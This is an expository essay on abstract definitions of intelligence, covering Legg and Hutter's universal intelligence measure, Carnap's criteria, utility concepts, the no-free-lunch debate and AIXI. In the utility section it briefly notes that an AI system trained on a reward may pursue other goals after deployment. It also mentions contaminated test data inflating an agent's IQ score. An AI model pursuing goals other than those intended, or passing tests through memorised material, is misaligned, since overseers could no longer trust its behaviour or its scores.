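# Abstract definitions of intelligence, predictive minds and internal utility

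## What do intelligence, agent, prediction and utility mean?

An abstract definition of intelligence mentions no particular species, body or task. Ordinary intelligence tests do not provide one. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that an IQ score always places a person relative to a larger group of people, so it is little use for comparing a crow with a chess program. Computer scientists, philosophers and neuroscientists have looked for definitions that would fit any system. They have borrowed most of their vocabulary: "agent" and "environment" from AI research, "belief" and "utility" from decision theory, and "prediction" from statistics and neuroscience.

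Three questions come up together in this work. Can we define intelligence without tying it to a species, a body or a task? Is a mind fundamentally a statistical model that predicts what it will observe? Do agents maximise a utility that exists inside them and that we could in principle measure? An answer to one question limits the answers to the others, but explaining how requires some vocabulary.

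### Agents and environments

An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions, and its environment is whatever it interacts with. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses, before they settle, how many will land heads. The player wins both coins for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one, and then the next round begins. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the observation is how the coins have landed, and the reward is either a dollar or nothing. Everything else in the game, including the payout rule, belongs to the environment.

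Reward here means a number that the agent receives from outside at each step. Legg and Hutter include it because an agent needs some way to learn what goal to pursue. A person can listen to an explanation, but a dog has to work out the goal from something like the treats a trainer gives it for the right trick. The same method works for a robot or a rat, and it leaves the goal open, since whoever builds the environment decides what earns the reward.

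Stated exactly, an environment is a set of probabilities. For every possible history of observations, rewards and actions, it gives the probability of each observation and reward that could come next. With fair coins, exactly one head turns up half the time and two heads a quarter of the time, whatever the player guessed. (The game is unusual in this. In chess, or in a kitchen, what an agent sees next depends heavily on what it has just done.)

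The agent's half of the loop is its policy, which is the rule, possibly random, by which it picks an action given the history so far. "Always guess one" is a policy. So is "guess one until two heads have come up three times running, then guess two". The definition doesn't refer to the machinery that carries out the rule, and Legg and Hutter allow a policy to belong to a computer program or to a human pressing keys. This makes the framework very general, but it also means that someone could know an agent's entire policy without knowing what, if anything, the agent wants.

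To compare policies one needs expected value, which is the average of the possible payoffs, with each payoff counted in proportion to its probability. For a guess of one head with fair coins, the sum is

(1/2 × $1) + (1/2 × $0) = $0.50.

For a guess of two heads, the expected winnings are (1/4 × $1) + (3/4 × $0) = $0.25. No single round pays 50 cents, but the average winnings from guessing one head get close to that figure over many rounds. With fair coins, the player should therefore always guess one.

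### Belief and prediction

The player may not know that the coins are fair. In that case, probability can also express a degree of belief, which is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how confident an agent is that something is true. Two people can hold different degrees of belief about the same coins without either making an arithmetic error, and a belief can fail to match the world. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a pizza delivery drone with a harmless goal. Its map labels a highway as the customer's address, so the drone leaves the pizza in traffic.

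Bayes's rule specifies how an agent should change its beliefs after an observation. The agent multiplies its old confidence in each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This raises its confidence in hypotheses that made the observation relatively likely and lowers its confidence in the others.

Suppose the player begins 90% sure that the coins are fair and gives the other 10% to the possibility that each is weighted to land heads nine times in ten. Two fair coins both land heads with probability 0.25, and two weighted ones with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Now two heads come up. The fair hypothesis gets 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.225 and the weighted one gets 0.10 × 0.81 = 0.081. After rescaling, the player's confidence that the coins are weighted has gone from 10% to about 26%. A second pair of heads takes it past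 one half, and by then the best guess has changed as well:

| Pairs of heads seen so far | Confidence that the coins are weighted | Expected winnings from guessing one | Expected winnings from guessing two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | $0.47 | $0.31 |
| 1 | 26% | $0.42 | $0.40 |
| 2 | 54% | $0.33 | $0.55 |

The player in this example has a small predictive model. A predictive model is an internal structure that yields probabilities for what the agent will observe, including what would follow from an action. We can score such a model without knowing what the player wants, by checking how much probability it gave to the results that occurred. Engineers train language models this way. According to Levine, a base language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next, and training adjusts the model so that the actual next word tends to get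 a higher probability.

### Utility as a ranking and utility as a distance

In the coin game, dollars stand in for whatever the player cares about. When there is no such stand-in, decision theorists use a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. A reward comes from outside the agent, while a utility function is supposed to describe the agent's own preferences, and the two can differ. Levine warns that an AI system trained by maximising a reward often does not seek that reward after deployment, especially in conditions unlike those of its training.

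A utility is ordinal if only the order of its numbers matters, and cardinal if the distances between them matter too. For example, if someone prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1.

The difference matters only when chance is involved. Suppose this person can choose between a cup of tea and a fair coin toss that gives coffee for heads and water for tails. On the first set of numbers, the toss has an expected value of (3 + 1)/2 = 2, the same as the tea. On the second set, it has an expected value of 50.5, which makes it much better than the tea. Both sets rank the drinks identically but lead to different conclusions about the gamble, so an ordinal utility can't be used to calculate expected value.

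The usual way to find the distances is to ask about gambles like this one. If water is set at 0 and coffee at 1, a drinker who is indifferent between tea and the fair toss puts tea at 0.5. If she prefers tea until the chance of coffee reaches 80%, she puts it at 0.8. The zero and the unit are conventions, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, changes no preference between gambles. "Coffee is twice as good as tea" therefore has no meaning on such a scale, but differences between utilities can be compared. For the drinker who puts tea at 0.8, the step from tea to coffee is a quarter of the step from water to tea.

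Expected utility is expected value with utilities in place of dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes its use as a theory of how people should decide under uncertainty from its use, common in classical economics, as a theory of how they do decide. Arguments for the normative theory generally start from axioms about consistent preference. Whether people actually decide this way is an empirical question, and someone could accept either theory without the other.

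### Choosing, craving and enjoying

Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) trace how economists gradually replaced that sense with another, in which the utility of an outcome is its weight in decisions. They call Bentham's notion experienced utility (how good or bad an outcome feels to the person who undergoes it) and the modern one decision utility. They give the example of a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. The two toasters therefore have equal decision utility for him, even though using the faulty one has much lower experienced utility.

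"Decision utility" covers two ideas that need different names. Suppose an economist explains a man's trip to Starbucks by his preference for coffee and his belief that the office has none. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) ask whether such a preference is only a compact description of what he does or a real state of his mind, as real as the electrons that physicists postulate without seeing them directly. They defend the second view, though many economists hold the first. A revealed utility is a utility function that an observer fits to an agent's choices, with no claim about what happens inside the agent. An internal utility is a quantity represented inside the agent that ranks its options and causes its choices.

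A smoker's revealed, internal and experienced utilities can all differ. She takes a cigarette whenever she has the chance, so her revealed utility is higher for smoking than for not smoking. A craving drives her to smoke, and that craving is at least a candidate for an internal utility. But she doesn't enjoy the cigarette, so its experienced utility is low.

The neuroscience behind this case comes largely from research on addiction. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, argue that the brain's dopamine system produces "wanting" but not liking. Their early evidence included rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant regions. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, yet they made the normal facial movements of liking when experimenters ran a sweet solution into their mouths. According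 to the theory, repeated drug use makes the wanting system increasingly reactive in people vulnerable to addiction, without changing liking.

Real smokers are seldom as clear-cut as the one above. Robinson and Berridge see little evidence that liking usually declines in addiction, and they think that people may want something they do not like at all only in a few extreme cases. In *The imbalance of self-reported wanting and liking is associated with the degree*, File, Petro and colleagues (2024) ran an online experiment with 123 current smokers. The gap between wanting and liking grew with nicotine dependence, but the correlation was weak, at 0.28. They also measured wanting indirectly, by asking the smokers to estimate how much willpower they would need to resist an imagined cigarette. Wanting without any liking is therefore a useful idealisation of the ordinary case, in which wanting has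 outgrown liking but some liking remains.

A second smoker shows why revealed and internal utility need separate names. Robinson and Berridge retell an anecdote from the psychologist Edwin Guthrie, who was explaining to a visitor that eating an apple is a good way to avoid smoking when the visitor pointed out that he was smoking. Guthrie had finished his apple and lit up out of habit, without noticing. Someone who recorded only what the two smokers did could fit the same utility function to both, although Guthrie may have had no craving. Even the first smoker's craving is not a full internal utility, because it is a single strong urge, while a utility in the decision theorist's sense would place all her options on a common scale.

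### Where goals come in

Legg and Hutter define intelligence, roughly, as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Any such definition has to specify the goals, and they use the reward signal, which is simple and requires no assumptions about the agent's inner life. But the score then measures success at a goal somebody else has set, so a very capable agent that pursued a different goal would do badly. Using the agent's own goals instead would require saying what they are and where to find them, which raises the question of whether the agent has a utility, revealed or internal.

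A definition based on prediction lets us check an agent's predictions against what happens without considering its wishes, but it must also account for how the agent acts. A player who knows the exact odds of the coin game still has no reason to guess one rather than two unless he would like the dollar. Supporters of predictive processing, the theory that brains work by predicting their input and correcting the errors, reply that the goal itself can be written as a probability distribution, with high probability on the observations the agent would like to receive. Levine sets out the mathematical form of this reply. For example, a creature that gives nearly all the probability to a body temperature of 37°C will find cold improbable, and it puts on a coat to make its prediction come true.

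Levine also shows that the translation works in both directions. The logarithms of those probabilities behave as a utility function over observations, and any bounded utility over observations can be written as such probabilities, up to a constant. On this version of the theory, the preferences are still there, expressed as probabilities. Whether prediction can do without goals depends on where the creature got the number 37.

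## What properties should an abstract definition of intelligence have?

Some definitions of intelligence are based on success and others on prediction, so we need standards for choosing between them. We can't check a definition of intelligence against a physical sample, as a chemist can check a definition of gold. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced the same difficulty in defining probability. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) adopts his conclusion that it makes little sense to ask whether a definition of such a concept is right, and that we can only ask whether it is satisfactory and whether it is more satisfactory than its rivals.

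### Carnap's four criteria

In 1950 Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one that is useful in science. His example was fish. People once used the word for almost anything that lived in the sea, including whales, dolphins and seals. Zoologists replaced this with a narrower concept that excludes those animals. The older usage wasn't mistaken, but the narrower concept was more useful to zoology because the animals still in the group have much more in common, so zoologists can state more general facts about them.

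Carnap had four criteria for a good replacement for an old concept. It should be similar enough to the old concept to serve in most cases where people used the old one. It should be exact, with clear rules for its use. It should be fruitful, meaning it helps scientists state many general laws. It should also be as simple as the other three criteria allow. Simplicity matters least, and scientists mostly use it to choose between concepts that meet the other criteria about equally well.

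Fruitfulness is the hardest of the four to judge in advance. Carnap thought that concepts for measuring (temperature) are generally more fruitful than concepts for comparing only (warmer), which are in turn more fruitful than concepts for just sorting things into classes (fish or not fish). But he knew of exceptions in psychology, where researchers had defined some quantities by exact instructions for a test, then dropped them after finding no laws connecting the scores with anything else. Chen therefore looks for two early signs of fruitfulness. Testing for the property should be practical, and whoever does better in the test should also tend to do better in similar situations outside it.

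### Judging definitions of intelligence

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Pei Wang applies Carnap's criteria to definitions of intelligence. He points out that the criterion of similarity to ordinary use rules out definitions that are too narrow or too broad. A definition that didn't apply to a normal human being would be about something else. One that relied on human biology or culture would make animal or extraterrestrial intelligence impossible by definition, and one so broad that it included every sorting program would be empty. To meet the criterion of exactness, a definition should also avoid words such as "mind", "thinking" and "consciousness" unless it defines them first, and defining them is no easier than defining intelligence.

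Wang sorts existing definitions of intelligence by what an intelligent machine would have to share with a person. Some require a brain-like structure, which he thinks is like defining flight as flying the way a bird does. Others require human-like behaviour, but an intelligent alien would be unlikely to talk like a human. A third group defines intelligence by the problems a system can solve, so someone has to decide which problems require intelligence. If those are the problems that only a human mind can solve, a problem stops counting once a computer solves it. AI textbooks tend to list functions such as learning and planning, which researchers then study separately and have trouble combining.

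Wang prefers a general principle that connects a system's whole experience with its behaviour. He defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. A published reply to him, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, accepts much of this but suggests giving success at tasks slightly more weight, which would bring the definition closer to how we talk about intelligence in animals and human experts.

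Many researchers assume that all these approaches will eventually converge, but Wang thinks they are different fields that share a name for historical reasons. Carnap found something similar with probability. Some people arguing about it meant how strongly evidence confirms a claim, others meant how often something happens in the long run, and Carnap could find no broader concept that covered both. If intelligence is like this, part of the disagreement over its definition will go away once people say which concept they want to replace.

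Chen applies all four criteria to the psychologist Edwin Boring's 1923 claim that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure. This definition does well on exactness, and for humans it has also been very fruitful, since IQ scores correlate with academic achievement and have uses in psychology, education and law. But it fits ordinary use badly, because cats, infants and people who cannot read have no score. Average scores have also risen by 5 to 25 points a generation (the Flynn effect), and many researchers doubt that intelligence has grown that fast. The definition is also less simple than it looks, because an IQ score combines several weighted subtests and then compares the total with other people's.

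### Legg and Hutter's list

Legg and Hutter based their list on what psychologists expect of a good intelligence test, asking which of those properties a definition for arbitrary machines should keep. One of their main criticisms was of the Turing test, in which human judges hold typed conversations and a computer passes if they cannot tell it from a person. To pass, a computer has to fake typing errors and slow arithmetic, so the test partly measures resemblance to humans. At least one person has failed it because a judge thought nobody could know so much about Shakespeare.

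The table lists Legg and Hutter's eleven properties. The running race and the dictionary phrase are Chen's examples, and most of the other violations are based on cases Legg and Hutter discuss.

| Property | What it demands | What would violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The definition captures intelligence, and not a part of it or something related | Ranking people by how fast they run 100 metres |
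| Meaningful | A high score tells us something worth knowing, whatever we call it | A puzzle score that predicts nothing except scores on similar puzzles |
| Informative | Every agent gets a value on one absolute scale | A pass or fail, or a relative score such as IQ |
| Wide range | The scale runs from the simplest learners to superhuman ones | An exam on which every animal scores zero |
| General | Performance on all kinds of task counts | A chess rating |
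| Unbiased | No culture or species has a built-in advantage | Testing rats by sight on something they learn more easily by smell |
| Fundamental | New technology gives no reason to revise the definition | Treating mental arithmetic as a hallmark of intelligence |
| Formal | The wording is precise, ideally mathematical | "The ability to understand and learn well" |
| Objective | Nobody's personal opinion affects the result | A verdict that changes with the judges |
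| Universal | Human beings are not the standard | Requiring a machine to excel at established human intelligence tests |
| Practical | Someone can carry out the measurement quickly and automatically | A sum over infinitely many environments |

Some of these properties overlap. For example, a definition that takes human beings as the standard is already biased towards one species. When Legg and Hutter compare other researchers' proposals, they drop "meaningful" and add two more properties. A definition should be dynamic, so that it directly reflects the ability to learn over time. Most IQ tests are not dynamic, because they record what somebody knows and can solve on the day, and a quick learner with little schooling may do badly. A definition should also be complete. W. D. Smith's proposal, which they criticise, is incomplete because it asks researchers to invent problems and add them to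 a common pool without specifying what the agent has to be good at.

### A definition need not be a test

Legg and Hutter's measure does not meet the requirement in the last row of the table. It scores an agent by its success across every environment that a computer could simulate, giving simpler environments more weight. The weights depend on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, which no algorithm can compute in general. *A clarification of misconceptions, myths and desired status of artificial intelligence* (Emmert-Streib, Yli-Harja and Dehmer, 2020) criticizes the measure for this and for being cumbersome and unintuitive.

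Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test, using randomness as an example. Mathematicians can define a random infinite sequence of 0s and 1s as one with no significant regularity, so that no program could compress it significantly. But nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice people run several statistical tests, each for one kind of pattern.

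Legg and Hutter conclude that we should keep the strict definition of randomness and look for better tests. Suppose we instead called a sequence random whenever it passed a given batch of tests. If the only test was whether 0s and 1s come up equally often, the sequence 010101… would count as random. We could add a test for alternation, but then somebody could construct a sequence with a different pattern that passed both tests.

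Chen mentions that researchers have built AI systems specifically to solve IQ problems. By Boring's definition, such a system is intelligent even if it can do nothing else. If we define intelligence separately from the test, we can say instead that the test failed to catch a special case.

This is a good argument against defining intelligence by a fixed set of tests. But a definition still needs some connection to measurement. If nobody could estimate an agent's total score, we could never tell which of two complicated agents was more intelligent. The comparison with randomness is also loose. One regularity that runs through a whole sequence proves that the sequence is not random, whereas failing in one environment proves very little about an agent's intelligence, since it lowers the total by no more than that environment's weight. Legg and Hutter accept that somebody needs to build a workable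 test. They suggest generating environments at random, running the agent in each, and weighting its scores by how simple the environments are.

### Conflicts between the demands

The properties in the table conflict with one another, most clearly freedom from bias and practicality. Any test that a person can finish has a limited number of tasks, which somebody has to choose. One designer may prefer logical puzzles, another verbal questions and a third visual patterns, and their choices will reflect their culture and their theories of intelligence. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing by including every computable environment, but this also makes the exact score impossible to compute.

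The definition still depends on the choice of reference machine, the universal computer (or, loosely, the programming language) used to measure program length. In a language with a built-in command for the rules of chess, chess would be a very simple environment, so a chess program would rank higher. Switching machines can change program lengths only by a limited amount, and Legg and Hutter expect the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly capable agents. But they admit that nobody has found an elegant way to remove this dependence.

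A definition's independence from species can also conflict with its fit with ordinary use. Legg and Hutter observe that much of the human brain processes information from the senses, and they wonder whether people might therefore score no higher on their measure than some machine learning algorithms. They have no data on this. Such a result would be surprising for a measure of something called intelligence, but it wouldn't necessarily rule out the definition. Zoologists stopped classifying whales as fish because the new classification made for better biology, and a definition that ranked people below a fairly simple program would need a similar scientific benefit to justify it.

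There is no formula for deciding how much of one property to give up for another. Wang thinks researchers mostly agree on which criteria are relevant but weigh them differently, so the final choice is partly subjective. Boring, for example, knew his definition was narrow but accepted this to get a rigorous starting point. Wang admires the exactness and simplicity of Legg and Hutter's definition but objects that it departs from the ordinary use of the word by assuming unlimited computing power.

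### Is behaviour enough?

All eleven properties concern what an agent does and how we score it, not how it works inside. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that seems to show why this is a mistake. The machine stores an enormous table with a sensible reply to everything a judge might say. It passes the Turing test just by looking up replies and printing them, apparently without any real intelligence.

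Nobody could build this table. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 characters, a number with 144 digits. Most are gibberish, but even the meaningful ones are far too many to store. However, Block's argument only requires that such a machine be possible in principle. If it is possible and is not intelligent, then intelligence cannot consist in good behaviour.

Legg and Hutter concede that the argument applies to their measure as much as to the Turing test. But an agent with a very high score can solve a huge range of problems, and they do not care whether it does so with a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. They reply in the same way to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese gives fluent written answers by following rules. They argue that their measure already includes any effect understanding has on performance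 in a well-defined situation, and they see no practical reason to include understanding that has no measurable effect.

Their answer follows almost inevitably from their framework, which treats an agent as just its policy. A table with an entry for every possible history is a policy written out in full. It can even reproduce learning, because its entry for a history in which the agent has already made a mistake can differ from its entry for one in which the agent hasn't. If a learner always acts as the table does, the two are therefore the same agent, and no scoring rule defined on policies could give them different scores.

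Other researchers would examine how a system works internally. Legg and Hutter cite R. R. Gudwin, who would judge a system by its architecture and algorithms as well as its performance, and David Dowe, who would require a machine to have a compressed representation of its subject. Dowe's condition excludes the table, which compresses nothing. Wang notes that people don't usually call it intelligent to solve a problem by trying every possibility, even when this works perfectly.

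Block's example is persuasive partly because we forget how the table got its contents. Somebody, or something, had to work out a sensible reply to every possible conversation, which would have taken a great deal of intelligence. That explains why the replies are good, but the machine that prints them could still be as unintelligent as Block supposed. This doesn't matter if the definition is only meant to compare what agents can achieve, because their behaviour in all environments is enough for that. But a definition in terms of policies can't explain how agents achieve it, since that depends on their internal workings.

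A much smaller table is the practical problem for testing, because a machine could easily store answers to the questions examiners are likely to ask. Chen describes a realistic case with two AI agents, one of whose training data included material related to an IQ test. That agent may score higher even though the other is better at everything else, and training data are now so large that it is hard to check for such material. An examiner who sees only the answers cannot tell memory from ability, and has to set new kinds of problem or study how the system works. Because no test covers all of an agent's behaviour, even someone who defines intelligence purely by behaviour may need evidence about how the agent works internally.

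### Does general intelligence exist?

Legg and Hutter ask for a general measure, but some researchers deny that there is anything general to measure. The best known is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner. He said on a podcast in December 2025 that human intelligence is highly specialised and that our belief that we are general is "simply an illusion", as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports. He gave the example of chess, which he said people play badly compared with machines because they lack the memory to search through many lines of play. He had objected to the phrase "artificial general intelligence" for the same reason in an earlier talk in Paris, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes.

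The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, seem to support the sceptics. They state roughly that all problem-solving methods do equally well on average across all possible problems, if every problem is weighted equally. Legg and Hutter report that Bruce Edmonds and others concluded from this that universal intelligence is impossible.

For example, suppose a device prints three letters, each of them H or T, and an agent sees the first two and has to guess the third. We count the eight possible printouts equally. Always repeating the second letter is right for HHH, THH, HTT and TTT, and always guessing its opposite is right for the other four. Every rule is right for exactly four printouts, because each pair of opening letters has two possible continuations and a guess can match only one of them.

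Now suppose that the device tends to repeat itself, so that HHH and TTT are each three times as likely as any other printout. The agent that repeats the second letter is right two thirds of the time, the agent that guesses the opposite is right one third of the time, and the agent that always guesses H is still right half the time. The first agent does better because its rule exploits a regularity in the device.

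This is how Legg and Hutter answer the objection. The theorems assume equal weights, and their measure gives simple environments more weight than complicated ones, so the theorems don't apply to it. Equal weighting would be a strange assumption about the actual world in any case. It amounts to supposing that the past tells us nothing about the future, and under that supposition no animal could gain anything by learning. (Legg and Hutter leave open whether some other theorem might limit how well any computable agent could do on their measure. They knew of none.)

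The reply preserves the idea of general intelligence, but if methods differ only once we have weighted the problems, then any claim that one agent is more intelligent than another depends on the weighting. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler problems. An ecologist might give more weight to the problems that animals meet in the wild, and could rank the agents differently.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered LeCun on different grounds, accusing him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from. But he held that brains are extremely general because they are approximate Turing machines (idealised computers that can run any program) and could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it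 remarkable that creatures who evolved as hunter-gatherers had invented chess.

The argument from Turing machines is weaker than it sounds, because an ordinary laptop with enough extra memory can also run any program, including any learning program. This kind of generality therefore doesn't distinguish a brain from a laptop. Legg and Hutter make the related point that an agent that tries a vast number of solutions may succeed eventually without being very intelligent. How quickly it learns is what counts, so the specialisation that Hassabis concedes becomes important again. His point about inventing chess is better evidence, since it concerns the variety of things that people have actually learned to do.

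Intelligence tests do not settle the matter either. People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, and the psychologist Charles Spearman gave the name g, for general intelligence, to what the tasks have in common. But this correlation is measured only among people, on tasks that people devised. It could be just as strong if all humans were limited to the same narrow range of abilities.

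LeCun has since helped to propose a replacement for the idea of general AI. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that AI should aim for superhuman performance in specialised areas. They define their alternative as intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important we do, and that can also fill the gaps where we have no skill. This is still a very broad ability to learn. The definition also needs a weighting of tasks, because someone has to decide which ones are important, and "important" here seems to mean important to humans.

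The two sides therefore disagree less about the facts than their language suggests. Legg and Hutter agree with LeCun that the human brain is quite specialised, and Hassabis accepts that some specialisation is unavoidable. Nobody in this dispute has shown that an agent could be best at everything, but a definition of general intelligence does not require such an agent if it treats generality as a matter of degree. On Legg and Hutter's measure, the chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, and a simple program that tracks which actions brought rewards scores higher, because the program can exploit regularities in many environments.

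### Seven properties to look for

The lists of Carnap and of Legg and Hutter reduce to seven properties. These exclude fruitfulness because, as Chen notes, only later science can show whether a definition was fruitful. They also exclude simplicity, because it serves mainly to break ties. Neither list includes neutrality between goals under that name, but Legg and Hutter had already asked for a definition that does not limit intelligence to particular senses, environments, goals or hardware in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006).

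- Fit with ordinary use: the definition applies in most of the cases where people already speak of intelligence, beginning with normal human beings.
- Exactness: its terms are clear enough that two careful readers would apply it in the same way.
- Independence from species and body: it does not favour human senses, human culture or biological brains.
- Range: it can place very simple learners and superhuman systems on the same scale, and it takes many kinds of task into account.
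- Independence from arbitrary choices: the ranking of agents does not change with the examiner's selection of tasks, judges or reference machine.
- Neutrality between goals: no single aim counts as success for everyone. If the number of offspring did, Legg and Hutter remark, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.
- Testability: someone can at least estimate the result, and the estimate is a guide to how the agent will do outside the test.

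## Can the ability to achieve goals be turned into a formula?

Legg and Hutter turned a loose idea about intelligence into an equation exact enough for other researchers to prove theorems about its faults. They began with ten definitions by psychologists. Alfred Binet wrote about adapting to circumstances, David Wechsler about acting purposefully and dealing effectively with the environment, and Robert Sternberg about achieving whatever you want in life. All ten involve an individual interacting with an environment. The individual can succeed or fail, which implies a goal. Most of the definitions also stress learning or adapting, which implies that the environment is partly unknown. Legg and Hutter therefore defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

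To make this exact, they needed a score for success in one environment, a precisely defined set of environments, and a rule for combining the scores.

### Success in one environment

An agent's score in an environment is the total reward it can expect there, but we have to decide how much early rewards should count compared with late ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. Another experiments for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent has about 90 and the second has 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to about 900.

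AI researchers usually deal with this by discounting, which means multiplying a reward by some factor, such as 0.95, for each round of delay. With that factor, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter rejected this because any fixed factor limits how far ahead an agent looks, and some task will always need more foresight. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

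They required instead that no environment ever give more than 1 in total reward. The timing of rewards can then differ between environments. One might give half its reward in the first round, while another spreads it over a million rounds. The value of a policy π in an environment μ, written V(π, μ), is the average total reward the policy earns there, so it is always between 0 and 1.

### Which environments to include

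Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, provided its rewards stay within the limit. These environments can still be random. For example, a program can calculate that a fair coin has a one-half probability of landing heads, even though it can't predict each toss.

Legg and Hutter leave out uncomputable environments because many have no finite description, so nobody could run an agent in them, and most have little structure to learn. Our own universe may be uncomputable, but they point out that no known law of physics is, and that a computable approximation would be very accurate even if somebody discovered such a law.

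This leaves infinitely many environments, so a simple average won't work. If every environment had the same positive weight, however small, the weights would add up to infinity, so some environments have to count for more than others.

### Why simpler environments count for more

Legg and Hutter based their weights on Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests reward people for using it. If a test asks how the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 continues, the right answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also starts with 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its fifth term is 58. We prefer 10 because "add two each time" is a much simpler rule.

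Occam's razor can fail in a particular case. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or no?" Whoever says yes gets the note. Any intelligent player will have learned to say yes by the thirteenth note, but when the player says yes to that one, the man pulls out a gun and shoots. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. To avoid rewarding this kind of luck, a measure of intelligence must ensure that agents who prefer simple hypotheses do better on average. It can do this by giving simple environments more weight.

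Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity, although difficulty might seem a more natural measure. They do so because Occam's razor concerns the complexity of hypotheses about how an environment works, including the parts that don't affect the reward. A complex environment can still be easy. For example, an environment could have a rich set of connections between actions and observations but pay the maximum reward whatever the agent does. An agent would have little hope of predicting what it will see there, yet doing nothing would be a perfect strategy. If Legg and Hutter gave easy environments the most weight, this one would be near the top, even though every agent earns the maximum reward in it.

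### Kolmogorov complexity and the final sum

Legg and Hutter measure complexity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on the reference machine. A string of a trillion 0s has low complexity, because a short program can print 0 repeatedly, while a long string with no pattern has high complexity. To apply this measure to environments, Legg and Hutter number them all in a list that a program could generate. The complexity of an environment μ, written K(μ), is the length of the shortest program that prints its number.

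Each environment gets the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so every extra bit of complexity halves the weight. The weight is also the chance of producing the environment's shortest program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. No program the machine accepts is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1.

The universal intelligence of a policy π is the sum, over all the environments μ, of weight times value:

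Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

For example, suppose there were only two environments, one with a complexity of 2 bits and the other with a complexity of 5. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. Agent A scores 1 in the first and 0 in the second, and agent B does the reverse:

- Agent A: (1/4 × 1) + (1/32 × 0) = 0.25
- Agent B: (1/4 × 0) + (1/32 × 1) ≈ 0.03

Agent A is about eight times as intelligent as agent B on this measure, although each has mastered one environment and failed completely in the other.

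### How the measure ranks some simple agents

Nobody can calculate the full sum, but Legg and Hutter argue that it ranks some simple agents sensibly. They compare four agents, and each should score higher than the one above it in the table.

| Agent | How it chooses | A pattern it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Picks any action with equal probability | All of them |
| Basic learner | Records the average reward that followed each action after each observation, and usually takes the best one | A reward for switching between two actions |
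| Learner with more memory | Keeps the same records for the last two rounds | A reward that requires a sacrifice first |
| Learner that looks ahead | Maximises the next two rewards together | Anything that needs a longer memory or more foresight |

Their example of a sacrifice is a playground slide. An agent gets a small reward for resting at the bottom and nothing for climbing, but sliding down in the next round gives a much larger reward than two rounds of rest. A learner that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, except when it climbs by chance.

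Deep Blue ranks below even the basic learner, because chess is only one environment and has very little weight. If chess needed a program of 1,000 bits, its weight would be about 1 in 10³⁰¹, so playing it perfectly would add almost nothing to the total. Legg and Hutter contrast Deep Blue with Garry Kasparov, who would still be a formidable player if the rules changed.

Their argument for the ranking is informal, and it leaves out a disadvantage of a larger memory. An agent with more records to fill in needs more experience before those records become useful. In the environment that rewards switching, the possible reward halves every round, so an agent that takes ten rounds to find the pattern has less than a thousandth of the total left to gain.

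### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined before he and Legg proposed their measure. AIXI starts by giving each environment a probability based on its weight, 2^(−K), then updates these probabilities by Bayes's rule. In every round it considers all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

AIXI has the highest universal intelligence almost by definition. An agent's universal intelligence is the average reward it would earn in an environment picked at random, with probabilities equal to the weights. (If the weights add up to less than 1, the remaining probability counts as zero reward.) AIXI is the strategy that maximises this average.

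No computer can run AIXI, because K can't be computed in general. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves the stronger result that no program can keep revising its guesses about what AIXI would do and eventually settle on the right answer. Such programs do exist for agents that come as close to AIXI's performance as we like.

### Changing the reference machine

The example with two agents assumed a particular reference machine. On another machine, the first environment might need 5 bits and the second only 2. Agent B would then lead by 0.25 to about 0.03, although neither agent had changed.

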